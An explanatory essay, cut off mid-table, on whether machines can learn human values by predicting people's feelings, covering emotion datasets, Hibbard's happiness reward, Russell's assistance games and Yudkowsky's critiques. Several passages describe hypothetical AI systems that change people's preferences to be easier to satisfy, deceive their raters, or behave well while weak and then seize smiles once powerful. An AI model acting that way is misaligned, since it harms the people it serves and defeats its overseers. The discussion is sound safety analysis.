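# Can a machine learn human values by predicting human feelings, without sharing them?

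## What it means to predict, learn and share human values

Computer programs can now estimate, often fairly well, how a piece of music, a video or an event will make a person feel. Engineers train them on examples that people have rated, and the programs then predict ratings for new ones. Value learning is a separate project in which a machine infers from evidence what people value, so that nobody has to write the values in by hand. Some researchers hope to combine the two, because what people feel seems to be evidence of what matters to them. Others doubt that such a machine would care about what it had learned, that it could care without feelings of its own, or that feelings are the right evidence.

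A program could predict that a song at a funeral will move a listener to tears from patterns in the sound alone, without feeling anything itself. *Music and Lyric Characteristics of Popular Dutch Funeral Songs* (Hanser, Mark and Vingerhoets, 2022) found such a pattern by comparing 150 songs popular at Dutch funerals with 150 others by the same artists, using the scores that Spotify computes for its tracks. The funeral songs scored lower on musical positiveness, energy and danceability, though their words were not especially negative.

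So far, this program has learned little about what the listener values. Earlier research reviewed by Hanser and colleagues suggests that personal meaning and memories may do more than the tune or lyrics to make people cry over music. Mourners also use funeral music to give in to their emotions, to regain their composure, or to show who the dead person was. A prediction of tears can be correct both for a widow who chose the song in order to cry and for a cousin who had hoped to get through the day without crying.

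The program does have some *cognitive empathy*, which means the ability to work out what someone else feels or would feel. It has no *affective empathy*, which means feeling something oneself in response to another's feeling, as a pallbearer might well up at the sight of the widow. (Some language models may have "functional emotions", internal states that affect behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not the model feels anything. A song predictor can do without them.)

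### The emotion in the song and the emotion in the listener

The emotion that a composer or singer puts into a song, such as grief, is the expressed emotion. The perceived emotion is what a listener hears in the song, and the felt emotion is what the listener feels in response. Music researchers mostly measure expressed emotion by asking listeners what they hear, so in practice they tend not to separate it from perceived emotion. Felt emotion needs a separate question. In *The Emotion-to-Music Mapping Atlas (EMMA)*, Strauss, Vigl and colleagues (2024) told listeners to report only their own feelings, and explained that a funeral march may sound sad without making anyone sad.

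Schubert (2013), in *Emotion felt by the listener and expressed by the music*, reviewed 19 studies that measured both the emotion listeners heard in music and the emotion they felt. Listeners often felt an emotion about as strongly as they heard it, or less strongly, and the gap was smaller for music they liked or had picked themselves. With sad music, listeners can also feel a different emotion from the one they hear. In *Sad music induces pleasant emotion*, listeners felt less tragic emotion than they heard in sad pieces, and more romantic and merry emotion.

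Sad music does not always please, either. Eerola and Peltola (2016), in *Memorable Experiences with Sad Music*, surveyed about 2,400 people in Finland and Britain and found three kinds of experience. Comforting sorrow and sweet sorrow were pleasant, and grief-stricken sorrow was not. The pleasant kinds were more common. A program that labels a song "sad" has not predicted which of these the listener will feel, and knowing that the listener cried would not be enough to tell. According to a survey cited in *Feeling moved by music*, people most often report feeling moved when music makes them cry.

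This matters because most of the training data records the emotion people perceive in music rather than the emotion they feel. Of the 47 music datasets that *Are We There Yet?* (2024) lists, seven record what listeners felt. The survey also mentions a study which concluded that music tends to produce the emotion people perceive in it. If so, labels for perceived emotion could stand in for labels for felt emotion. Schubert's review makes this plausible for music people love, but the substitution seems unreliable for a song that somebody else chose for a funeral.

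### Ways of describing a feeling

The most common scheme describes a feeling with two numbers. *Valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and *arousal* is how excited or calm it is. Both are high for joy at a wedding and low for gloom on a wet Sunday. The two numbers are easy to collect and predict, but they miss some differences between feelings. Strauss and colleagues point out that fear and anger get nearly the same scores, as do tenderness and nostalgia.

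The alternative is to use many categories. Strauss and colleagues had listeners choose among 45 emotion words, then grouped the words under nine headings such as wonder, nostalgia and tension. Other researchers use 27 categories. Researchers disagree about the right number. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes two teams that showed people the same 2,185 short videos. One team found 27 dimensions of emotion and the other found three: valence, arousal and a new one they called generalizability.

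The teams asked different questions and used different rules for counting dimensions. The team that found 27 had viewers pick from 34 emotion categories and kept every statistically reliable dimension, however little it added. The team that found three used ratings on 28 scales and kept the dimensions that explained most of the variation. Lin and colleagues, two of whom produced the three-dimension result, conclude that their own method captures most of what people experience, while the other captures the distinctions people can reliably draw between emotion concepts. If they are right, a program can predict valence and arousal well and still miss a distinction people care about, such as whether a film frightened them or made them angry.

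Neither scheme explains why a person has the feeling. *Appraisal theory* tries to. It holds that an emotion comes from a person's judgement of what an event means for their goals. The version that Sacchi and Dan-Glauser (2025), in *Understanding the Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits and the Cognitive Appraisals*, describe has four groups of judgements:

- Relevance: is this new, is it pleasant, does it bear on my goals?
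- Implications: who caused it, what will follow, does it help or hinder me?
- Coping potential: can I deal with it?
- Normative significance: does it fit my idea of myself, and the norms I live by?

Two people can feel differently about the same situation. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding of emotion* gives the example of two drivers in a traffic jam. The one who is late is angry, and the one with nowhere to be hardly minds. A single person can also have conflicting judgements. *Conscious experience and emotion* gives the example of a chocolate bar, which is pleasant in itself but stirs up bad feelings in someone on a diet.

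If the theory is right, feelings carry information about goals, which is a large part of why anyone would use them to learn about values. Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) argue in *How Would The Viewer Feel?* that emotions are strong indicators of what people value because they evaluate events in relation to goals. But inferring someone's goals from their feelings is harder than predicting their feelings from their goals. The angry driver may be late for a job interview or for a robbery. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can reconstruct the judgements behind a feeling, for example in *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026).

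### How to score a prediction

Two measures of accuracy are common in this field, and the same program can score very differently on them. Suppose listeners rate five songs for pleasantness from 1 to 9, and two programs predict each song's average rating.

| Song | Average rating | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funeral ballad | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Slow hymn | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Film theme | 5 | 5 | 7 |
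| Folk song | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Dance hit | 8 | 7 | 9 |

The *correlation*, r, measures how closely predictions and ratings move together, from −1 to 1. For each song, we multiply the rating's difference from the mean rating (5) by the prediction's difference from the program's mean prediction (also 5 for Program A). We then add up the results: (−3)(−2) + (−1)(−2) + (0)(0) + (1)(2) + (3)(2) = 16. Dividing by the square root of 20 × 16, where 20 and 16 are the sums of the squared differences for the ratings and for the predictions, gives r = 0.89. Its square, 0.80, is the share of the variation in ratings that a straight-line fit to the predictions explains.

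*R²* compares the program's squared errors with those from always guessing the average. Program A is off by one point on four songs and exact on the fifth, so its squared errors add up to 4. Always guessing the average, 5, gives squared errors that add up to 20, so R² is 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. A perfect program would get 1, and one no better than the constant guess would get 0.

Program B's answers are always two points higher than Program A's. Its r is still 0.89, because adding a constant to every answer doesn't change r. But its squared errors add up to 24, so R² is 1 − 24/20 = −0.20, which is worse than the constant guess. Program B would rank songs well, but its answers are useless for judging whether the funeral ballad is unpleasant to hear.

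Both programs also predict average ratings, which is easier than predicting one listener's rating. Each rating combines something that most listeners share with something personal, such as taste, mood or a memory. Suppose the personal part has five times the variance of the shared part. Averaging over k listeners whose personal parts are independent divides the personal variance by k, so a program that captured the shared part exactly would reach r = 1/√(1 + 5/k). The same program would therefore reach 0.41 against one listener and 0.89 against the average of twenty.

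The five-to-one assumption roughly fits the data. Strauss and colleagues estimated how reliable the average emotional profile of a music excerpt becomes as the number of raters grows, on a scale where 1 means perfectly stable. They got 0.49 with five raters, 0.64 with ten, 0.76 with twenty and 0.81 with thirty. The five-to-one assumption gives 0.50, 0.67, 0.80 and 0.86. Averaging removes noise, but it also removes real differences between listeners. How much a listener liked the excerpt was the best predictor of how strongly they felt, ahead of mood and familiarity. A high score against averages is therefore evidence about an audience rather than about one person, such as the widow.

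### Where feelings and values part

Suppose the widow's husband asked for his football club's song at his funeral. She has always found it ghastly, and her *feeling* on hearing it now would be pain. Her *preference* is a quiet hymn. Worn out, she ticks the first title on the funeral home's playlist, and that is her *choice*. Another kind of song, one that let her cry among friends, might be best for her *wellbeing*. But she promised him, and when she thinks it over she believes that a promise to the dead is still binding. That is her *considered value*, and she follows it by having the football song played.

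Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, similarly distinguishes the things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what their behaviour shows they prefer), informed preferences, interests and values. By values he means, roughly, what is good or bad and what people ought to promote. He adds that in practice a machine could only follow somebody's beliefs about these. People disagree even about what wellbeing is. Mazeika and colleagues treat pleasantness as a measure of it, citing the philosopher Henry Sidgwick among others. Gabriel notes that the most widespread accounts also include health, education, autonomy and relationships.

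Much technical work ignores these distinctions. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in. The 82% figure is more reliable because the readers agreed more closely on that question. It is also less surprising given that the team found the papers through citations of four well-known works on training AI from human preferences and feedback. Still, the practice is common enough to have critics, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues at length against treating preferences as basic.

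### Learning a value and acting on it

*Value Learning*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, credits the idea of value learning to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* treats it as the problem of building a system that learns what to value, for instance from examples that people have labelled. Researchers have mostly used people's choices as evidence of their values. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program uses a person's actions to infer the *reward*, the number that the person appears to be trying to increase.

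Inferring rewards from behaviour is difficult because, as Gabriel explains, many different rewards fit the same behaviour. The widow's tick on the playlist could reflect love of that song or exhaustion. A program that also knew how she felt on hearing the song could rule out some of the explanations. The inferred rewards also generally lack an explicit link to any particular human value, according to *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

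Suppose it works, and the program learns to give every song a score for predicted pleasantness. An engineer can use the same score in two ways. As a *predictor*, the program only receives a song and outputs its score. As an *objective*, the score is something a system acts to increase, by searching through songs or writing new ones and picking whichever scores highest. Funeral songs score low on musical positiveness, so a predictor would correctly mark the widow's song as unpleasant for her, but a system with the score as its objective would play something cheerful at the funeral.

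Engineers call such a score a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people pursue it as a target. Small errors matter little when the score is only used for prediction, but a system that searches for high scores will tend to find the cases where the score is wrong.

### Three ways to share a value

People say that a machine should "share our values", and they can mean at least three things by it.

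People who say a machine shares human values may mean that it has the same feelings, as two sisters both grieve for their father. They may mean that it has the same goals, but this can cause conflict, as when two brothers both want their father's watch. Or they may mean that its goal is to serve people's values, as a good undertaker does. He need not grieve, and he doesn't want the football song for himself, but he makes sure the widow can keep her promise.

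The hope is that a machine could learn what people value by predicting their feelings, and then serve those values without having the feelings itself, much as an undertaker can serve a widow without sharing her grief. The objection that knowing is not the same as caring is about the machine's goals. A con man may read the widow's feelings as well as the undertaker does and use them to cheat her, so the ability to predict feelings doesn't determine whether a machine will serve people or exploit them.

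Those who say that a machine must share human feelings treat sharing in the first sense as necessary for sharing in the third. They argue that a machine without something like grief of its own will not reliably serve grieving people, or will not understand what it is serving. The undertaker is a weaker counterexample than he seems, because he has presumably lost someone himself. The objection that feelings are a poor guide to values is about what a machine should serve, so it would apply even to a machine that felt everything the widow feels, since her feelings were against the football song.

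Some of these views are compatible. A machine might learn a good deal about what people value by predicting their feelings, without becoming any more likely to act on their behalf. Its designers would then have to give it that goal in some other way.

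## The view that predicted feelings can teach a machine what people value

A machine that predicts people's happiness could also have their happiness as its goal. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed building machines this way in 2001. He expected them to become far more intelligent than people, and he did not trust rules to keep them safe, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. Rules are ambiguous and someone has to judge how they apply, so Hibbard worried that a machine would treat them like "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

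### Happiness as a built-in reward

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) suggested giving machines emotions instead of laws. He used "emotions" to mean the values that encourage or discourage behaviour while an animal or machine learns. The main emotion would be love for all humans, which he described as wanting people to be happy and prosper.

Engineers would build this love in two steps. First they would train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Then they would build the result into a more complex machine as its reward, so that people's happiness reinforced the machine's recent behaviour and their unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard also wanted the machine to learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict share prices. Its reward would include those predictions, along with measures such as health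 and wealth.

Hibbard expected such machines to be conscious, but neither of the two steps requires consciousness. The machine doesn't need to feel a widow's grief, and he thought giving it any interests of its own would be very dangerous. He also saw that a machine rewarded for average happiness might let unhappy people die, which would raise the average. His model was a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it.

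The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that a machine clever enough to do that could tell a smiley from a human face. But he later found a different mistake in his proposal, which by 2008 aimed at "long-term life satisfaction". Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, conceded that the machine would get more reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. Better recognition of satisfaction wouldn't help, because the modified people really would be satisfied.

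Hibbard's fix was to have people as they are now judge the future. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a machine that scores outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another. *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019) explains how it would work. One program learns a model of the world and the people in it, but takes no action. A second program, which does act, shows possible futures to its models of present-day people and has them rate each one from 0 to 1. It then adds up the ratings, giving more weight to improvements for people who are badly off.

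Suppose a drug would make the widow stop caring about her promise to her husband and leave her content. The machine uses a model of the widow as she is today, however, and she would presumably rate that future near zero. Hibbard leaves it as an interesting question how people would rate futures in which their values have changed. People welcome some changes in their values, and go to school or into therapy partly to get them.

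By this time Hibbard had also stopped treating happiness as a summary of what people value. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, a 2012 exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of an AI safety research institute, he says that reasonable people would not want a universe full of tiny minds enjoying constant pleasure. He doubts that anyone could write down an accurate summary of human values. Linguists spent generations writing rules for language, but programs built on those rules worked poorly, and programs that learned statistically from real usage did better. He expects statistical learning to work better for values too. The comparison looks stronger now, given what language models have since learned from text, though people leave a much clearer record of how they speak than of what they value.

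### Why feelings might beat clicks

Mazeika and colleagues make a more modest case, starting from the goals engineers already give their systems. A video company wants to serve its users but can't easily measure whether it does, so its system maximises clicks or watch time. Videos that provoke envy or anger can hold people's attention without doing them any good. A system that could predict how a video would make people feel might have a better target than watch time, even if that target was imperfect.

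They also note that many philosophers think values derive from subjective experience, and that emotions make up a large part of that experience. They call pleasure the least contentious intrinsic good, meaning something good in itself and not only for what it leads to. People who disagree over whether knowledge or achievement is good in itself can usually agree that pleasure is. If so, a machine that models pleasure well has learned part of what is valuable, whichever theory of value is right.

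Mazeika and colleagues think people's choices are a weaker guide, because people don't always choose what they prefer, and what they prefer doesn't always improve their wellbeing. They borrow the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a cheap, highly addictive pill that gives no pleasure. If satisfying preferences were all that mattered, people should get themselves addicted, because they could then satisfy a strong preference every day. They also point out that American happiness has not risen since 1970, although real economic output per person has more than doubled. This is a reason to doubt that wealth is a good proxy for wellbeing, but it doesn't show that predicted pleasantness is a better one.

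The company Hume AI, which sells data and tests for building voice systems, makes a similar argument. It credits the philosopher David Hume with the idea that emotions drive choice and wellbeing, and concludes that "algorithms should be guided by our emotions". Its founder, Alan Cowen, led the research behind the 27 emotion categories that Mazeika and colleagues use. In *Can AI Teach Itself to Improve Our Well-Being?*, Cowen argues that the future of technology depends on measuring wellbeing so that engineers can optimise their algorithms for it, though he has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

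Mazeika and colleagues fear that machines that maximise only pleasure could lead to something like *Brave New World*. They suggest that engineers also aim for "emodiversity", the variety of emotions a person experiences, which earlier research linked to less anxiety and depression. Their measure works roughly as a count, so a video that evokes four emotions equally scores 4. However, they compute it from the pooled answers of all of a video's viewers, so four viewers who each felt a different single emotion would also produce a 4, even though none of them had a varied experience.

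### The video experiment

To test whether machines can make such predictions, the team built two datasets. The first, Video Cognitive Empathy (VCE), has 61,046 short videos from Reddit and Instagram, averaging about 14 seconds. The team removed the sound so that people would respond to what happens in a video and not to its soundtrack. About 13 paid raters watched each video, picked the emotions it made them feel from a list of 27, and rated the strength of each from 1 to 10. These labels record the emotions raters felt, unlike the labels in most music datasets.

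The team trained models on 50,000 of the videos and tested them on the rest. A prediction counted as correct if the model's top emotion was among the three that raters had reported most strongly. The best model, VideoMAE, scored 68.9%, and two others came within about three points of it. Random guessing would score 11.1% (3 in 27), but always answering "amusement" scored 35.7%, which is a more useful comparison. CLIP, a model that links images to text and had no training on these labels, scored only 28.4%.

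This test is lenient in one respect, because a model can pass it without predicting much of the mixture of feelings a video produces. If raters felt mostly awe with some fear and surprise, "surprise" counts as correct.

The second dataset, Video to Valence (V2V), has 26,670 of the same videos, along with raters' judgements of which of two videos is more pleasant. The team trained a model called STAM to give each video a single score. The difference between two videos' scores sets the probability that one is more pleasant than the other. Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' answers more probable.

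The team tested the model on pairs of videos and on lists of three or four, where it had to get the whole order right. They tested it with and without two kinds of extra training, one using the emotion labels from VCE and the other using Kinetics, a large collection of clips labelled with the human actions in them.

| Training of the larger STAM model | Correct pairs | Correct lists |
|---|---|---|
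| Pleasantness rankings only | 63.4% | 26.7% |
| With emotion labels | 63.4% | 26.8% |
| With action labels | 86.7% | 44.6% |
| With both | 86.4% | 43.2% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 17% |

Action labels greatly improved the model's predictions of which of two videos people would find more pleasant, while emotion labels barely helped. With a smaller version of the model, emotion labels raised accuracy on these pairs by half a point or less. It seems that a model that can recognize what is happening in a video, such as someone falling off a bicycle or stroking a cat, can mostly predict whether people will find it pleasant. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an easy way to teach a model what people find pleasant, but less so for the idea that emotion labels carry extra information about what people value, since they added little even to predictions of pleasantness.

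The emotions that raters themselves reported were much more informative. A simple statistical model given all 27 reported emotions for both videos picked the more pleasant one 89.6% of the time. Given only reported joy, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of positive emotion isn't enough to predict fine differences in pleasantness. But joy was only one of many pleasant emotions on the list, and a kitten video might get plenty of adoration and amusement but no joy. The low score may therefore be due more to testing joy alone than to any weakness of positive emotion as a predictor.

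### What the raters agreed on

The results for pleasantness cover only the easy cases. Nine raters judged each pair, and the team kept the pair only if at least eight of them agreed. If the wider population of raters split 95 to 5 over a pair, it would pass this filter about 93% of the time, compared with about 20% for a 70 to 30 split and about 4% for an even split. The filter therefore removes most of the pairs on which tastes differ, as when one mourner loves a football song and another finds it ghastly.

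It also means that individual raters agreed with the recorded answers at least eight times out of nine, or 89% of the time. The best model therefore did slightly worse than the raters, on questions chosen because the raters found them clear.

The model scored lower on lists than its score on pairs would suggest. A model that gets 13.3% of pairs wrong should get at most 26.6% of three-video lists wrong, because each list contains two neighbouring pairs. For four-video lists, which contain three, the limit is 39.9%. The model got 55.4% of lists wrong, so it must have done worse on the pairs in those lists than on pairs in general.

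For many of the pairs the team chose, raters had reported very different emotions but the team's models had predicted similar ones. This made the task harder for video models and easier for the statistical model that used the reported emotions. On randomly chosen pairs, the gap between 86.7% and 89.6% might shrink or reverse.

Another problem is that the V2V answers mix a rater's own pleasure with a guess about other people's and an imagined experience of the scene. Raters for VCE reported their own feelings, but for V2V the team asked which video *other* raters would find more pleasant, and told people to use their own opinion only if they were uncertain. The team also suggested imagining being next to the person holding the camera. A horror fan who enjoys a frightening clip should still mark it as the less pleasant one if she thinks most people would.

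A model that predicts what nearly everyone finds unpleasant could still help avoid obvious harm, and the team did not claim more than that for individuals. Their 400 raters were mostly in the United States. They discourage using the labels in real products and warn that such predictions could make persuasive media more effective.

But the experiment tests only the first step of the argument, from a video to a feeling. Ratings of pleasantness and of the 27 emotions are both reports of feelings, so predicting one from the other doesn't reveal a viewer's goals. To test the step from feelings to values, researchers would have to ask the same people what they were trying to achieve, or what they still endorsed on reflection, and check whether their feelings predicted their answers.

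### Learning a preference without adopting it

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began from an idea close to Hibbard's. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports that in 2014 he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the Paris metro to learn his part for a choir rehearsal. The beauty of the music made him think that the purpose of AI should be "the aggregate quality of human experience". He then wondered how a machine could know what that was.

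The answer he settled on replaces experience with preference. In Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which summarises his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he sets out three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

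In a passage of the book reprinted in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell uses "preferences" to cover anything a person might want, "from pizza to paradise". He calls "putting in values" the mistake he wants engineers to avoid, because the values are so hard to get right. Instead, a machine should learn to predict which life each person would prefer. In principle, it could keep a separate model for each of the world's billions of people, while treating its predictions as uncertain and incomplete.

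Such a machine doesn't take on the preferences it learns. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, gives the example of a robot that watches people in the morning and learns that they want coffee. The robot shouldn't come to want coffee itself. It should have one fixed objective, to do well by the person, and use what it learns about coffee to do that better. On this account, a machine could serve human values without sharing human wants. This assumes that engineers can give the machine the fixed objective in the first place.

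The paper turns the idea into what researchers now call an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only probabilities for its possible values and updates them as it watches the human act. Because its reward depends on the true θ, the robot has a reason to learn it.

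The human also has a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a person who needs paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. She makes two items, in any mix, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she acted as though she were alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that took this choice at face value would conclude that θ was between 0.5 and 1, estimate it at 0.75 if it had no other information, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her.

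If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth 1, but the robot infers that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own work and gains 3.2 from the robot's. The same choice leaves her better off for any θ from just above 0.5 up to about 0.55.

People who know a machine is learning from them may behave differently, and the machine has to allow for this. The same presumably applies to feelings. A widow who knew the funeral home's software was reading her face might grimace at a song more than she otherwise would, to make sure it registered her dislike.

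### Why an uncertain machine asks first

Russell's main reason for keeping the machine uncertain is safety. In an example from Quanta Magazine, a robot called Robbie could book an expensive hotel room for a woman called Harriet. Robbie estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10, and that doing nothing is worth 0. Robbie can also ask Harriet and let her switch it off if she objects.

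If every value in that range is equally likely, booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Robbie asks, Harriet will refuse in the 40% of cases where she would dislike the room, and those cases are worth 0. The other 60% are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Robbie therefore does better by letting her decide. Russell and his collaborators proved that this holds generally unless the robot is certain of what she would choose.

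With these numbers, asking is the best option even if Harriet sometimes makes mistakes, as long as she gives the wrong answer less than about 31% of the time. But if Robbie were certain that the room was worth exactly +10, asking would gain nothing, and any chance of a mistaken refusal would be a reason not to ask. Russell also notes that an uncertain machine that can't learn anything more about its objective may as well act on the average, which here means booking the room.

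This creates a difficulty for using predicted feelings in Russell's scheme. They would fit naturally as evidence, since crying and wincing are behaviour, and a program that had learned from thousands of viewers what usually makes people wince would start with a better guess about Harriet. But the V2V model gives each video a single score, with no indication of how far a particular viewer might depart from it. A machine that treated this score as Harriet's actual reward would have no reason to ask her anything. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues more generally that a robot will stay under the supervision of an imperfectly rational human only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what she wants. Ordinary neural networks, which output one definite prediction, don't do this by default.

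VCE comes closer to Russell's approach, because its models predict a spread of emotions for each video, but that spread describes differences between viewers. A machine could treat it as a set of guesses about one new viewer and narrow them down as it learned more about her. That would fit Russell's approach much better than maximising an average.

### The view in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still developing assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents them as an alternative to the usual way of training AI assistants, in which people rate a system's answers and the system learns to earn high ratings. Such a system can gain by deceiving its raters. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person really wants, so deceiving the person doesn't increase it. The paper tests the approach in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a structure without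 knowing beforehand what it should look like. The assistant has to work out the goal from what the person does, though a Minecraft house is a far simpler goal than a good funeral.

The theory usually assumes that people know what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for instance, studies games in which the human knows the objective from the start and the robot does not. The widow may not know whether she wants to cry or stay composed until the music begins. Russell mentions work on people who don't know their own preferences, so his framework can accommodate her, but the machine would then have to learn from someone who was still finding out what she wanted.

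Changing preferences are harder to handle. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a person's preferences to differ from one round to the next, as long as the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins. This covers someone whose tastes drift as she gets older, but not a machine that changes her tastes, which is the problem that made Hibbard abandon his first proposal. Russell lists the same problem as open, since nobody has yet ensured that machines have no incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

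Some researchers at the large AI companies also hope that machines can learn what is good for people. Researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities contributed to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that work on AI safety has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology long concentrated on illness. It calls for systems that "explicitly understand, model, and enhance" human flourishing, which it takes to include health, meaning, character and close relationships as well as satisfaction with life.

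They are wary of the use Hibbard first had in mind. They warn that a system that treats wellbeing as a single quantity to maximise could push people towards somebody else's idea of a good life. They want users and communities to decide what a system should aim for, including whether it should look after their long-term development or simply follow instructions. Under that arrangement, a program could tell the widow that the football song will probably hurt to hear, and then play it because she asked.

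## The view that knowing what people feel is not caring about it

A con man can read a widow's feelings well without caring about her, and critics of Hibbard's proposal have argued since 2003 that a machine could do the same. They use "caring" to mean having people's happiness as a goal, whether or not the machine feels anything.

The best known of these critics is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and Hibbard argued on and off from 2003 to 2008, and much of their disagreement came from treating two different failures as one.

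### Mannequins and smiley faces

In 2003 Hibbard still planned to reward a machine for happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list that a euphoria drug or quintillions of microscopic mannequins would satisfy this goal. He thought the danger would stay hidden, because the machine would behave well as long as it was too weak to replace people, or predicted that it would lose if it tried.

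Hibbard (2003) replied that Yudkowsky was describing a reflex, not an intelligent mind. An intelligent machine, he argued, would build a model of the world and use it to predict long-term effects. It would learn that people are happy when they have loving families, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappy when they are lonely or addicted to drugs. A baby first loves its mother for warmth and milk, and then develops a much richer attachment. Hibbard said the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, yet he never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

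This example weakens Hibbard's argument. If he valued only the sound, the tape recording would do. He rejects it because he cares about his wife, and he values the sound as a sign of how she is. A machine with a rich model of the world would distinguish the wife from the tape, but if its reward came from the sound, it would have no reason to prefer the wife. Hibbard's stronger argument was that the same objection applies to any goal tied to something measurable, and that designers can read whatever they like into a goal tied to nothing measurable.

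The smiley faces appeared in a 2006 draft book chapter by Yudkowsky. Hibbard (2006) replied that he had never proposed the crude neural networks the chapter discussed, and that any superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do. He had also replaced his 2001 design in 2004. In the newer design, one process keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, and people's agreement reinforces what it learns. A second process learns how to act, and its reward is the happiness that the first process recognises.

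In his public reply, Hibbard called it self-contradictory to suppose that such a clever machine would mistake a smiley for a face. But in the same reply he described reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means. If the two are separate, there is no contradiction, because a machine could know that a smiley is not a person and still get its reward from smileys.

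### Telling pictures apart and sorting them

Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a human smile. Even a trivial program can do that by checking whether two image files are identical. Sorting pictures into "happy" and "not happy" is a different task, because the right answer depends on what the person who wants them sorted has in mind, which isn't in the pictures.

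In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about the US Army that he says may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photos of tanks hidden among trees and 50 photos of trees alone. It then sorted another 100 photos perfectly. When the Pentagon tried it on new photos, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. In his 2006 message, Yudkowsky wrote that a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake with the same photos.

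A set of labelled examples fits an enormous number of concepts. With four pixels, each black or white, there are 16 possible images and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them into two groups. If someone labels ten of the images, six remain, and 2⁶ = 64 ways of sorting still fit every label. For any unlabelled image, 32 of these put it in each group, so the program's choice depends on its built-in biases. Yudkowsky's example uses images of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such images, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to the power of that number.

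Learning programs do have useful biases in how they generalize, or they would never work. Yudkowsky worried about cases unlike any in the training data. He mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage. Photos of living and dead people in ancient Greece might teach a program to tell the living from the dead, but they couldn't teach it whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody then was on life support, so that question didn't affect the labels.

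Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's 2004 design had the same problem, because the machine would need a concept of agreement and might fill the world with tiny speakers saying "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard repudiated one part of his 2001 paper, the idea of fixing in advance how the machine recognizes emotions, though he wasn't sure it would inevitably lead to disaster. Yudkowsky offered to mention the 2004 design in a footnote and link to Hibbard's reply, but said the two designs did not differ in any way that mattered.

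Yudkowsky was probably too pessimistic about learning from examples. *Magical Categories* ridicules the idea of making a chess player by showing a neural network winning and losing games. A few years later, a network that had learned Go from human games and from playing itself could beat strong Go programs without searching through future moves.

### The wrong concept and the wrong goal

At the end of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky changes the argument by supposing that Hibbard has succeeded and that the machine's concept of a smile matches Hibbard's in every case. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles. It does this even though its concept of a smile is correct, because its goal is smiles rather than the happiness people wanted.

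To see how the two failures differ, suppose a funeral home's software chooses what happens at a service, and its reward is the number of smiles a camera counts.

| Plan | Comfort to mourners | Smiles, crude camera | Smiles, perfect camera |
|---|---|---|---|
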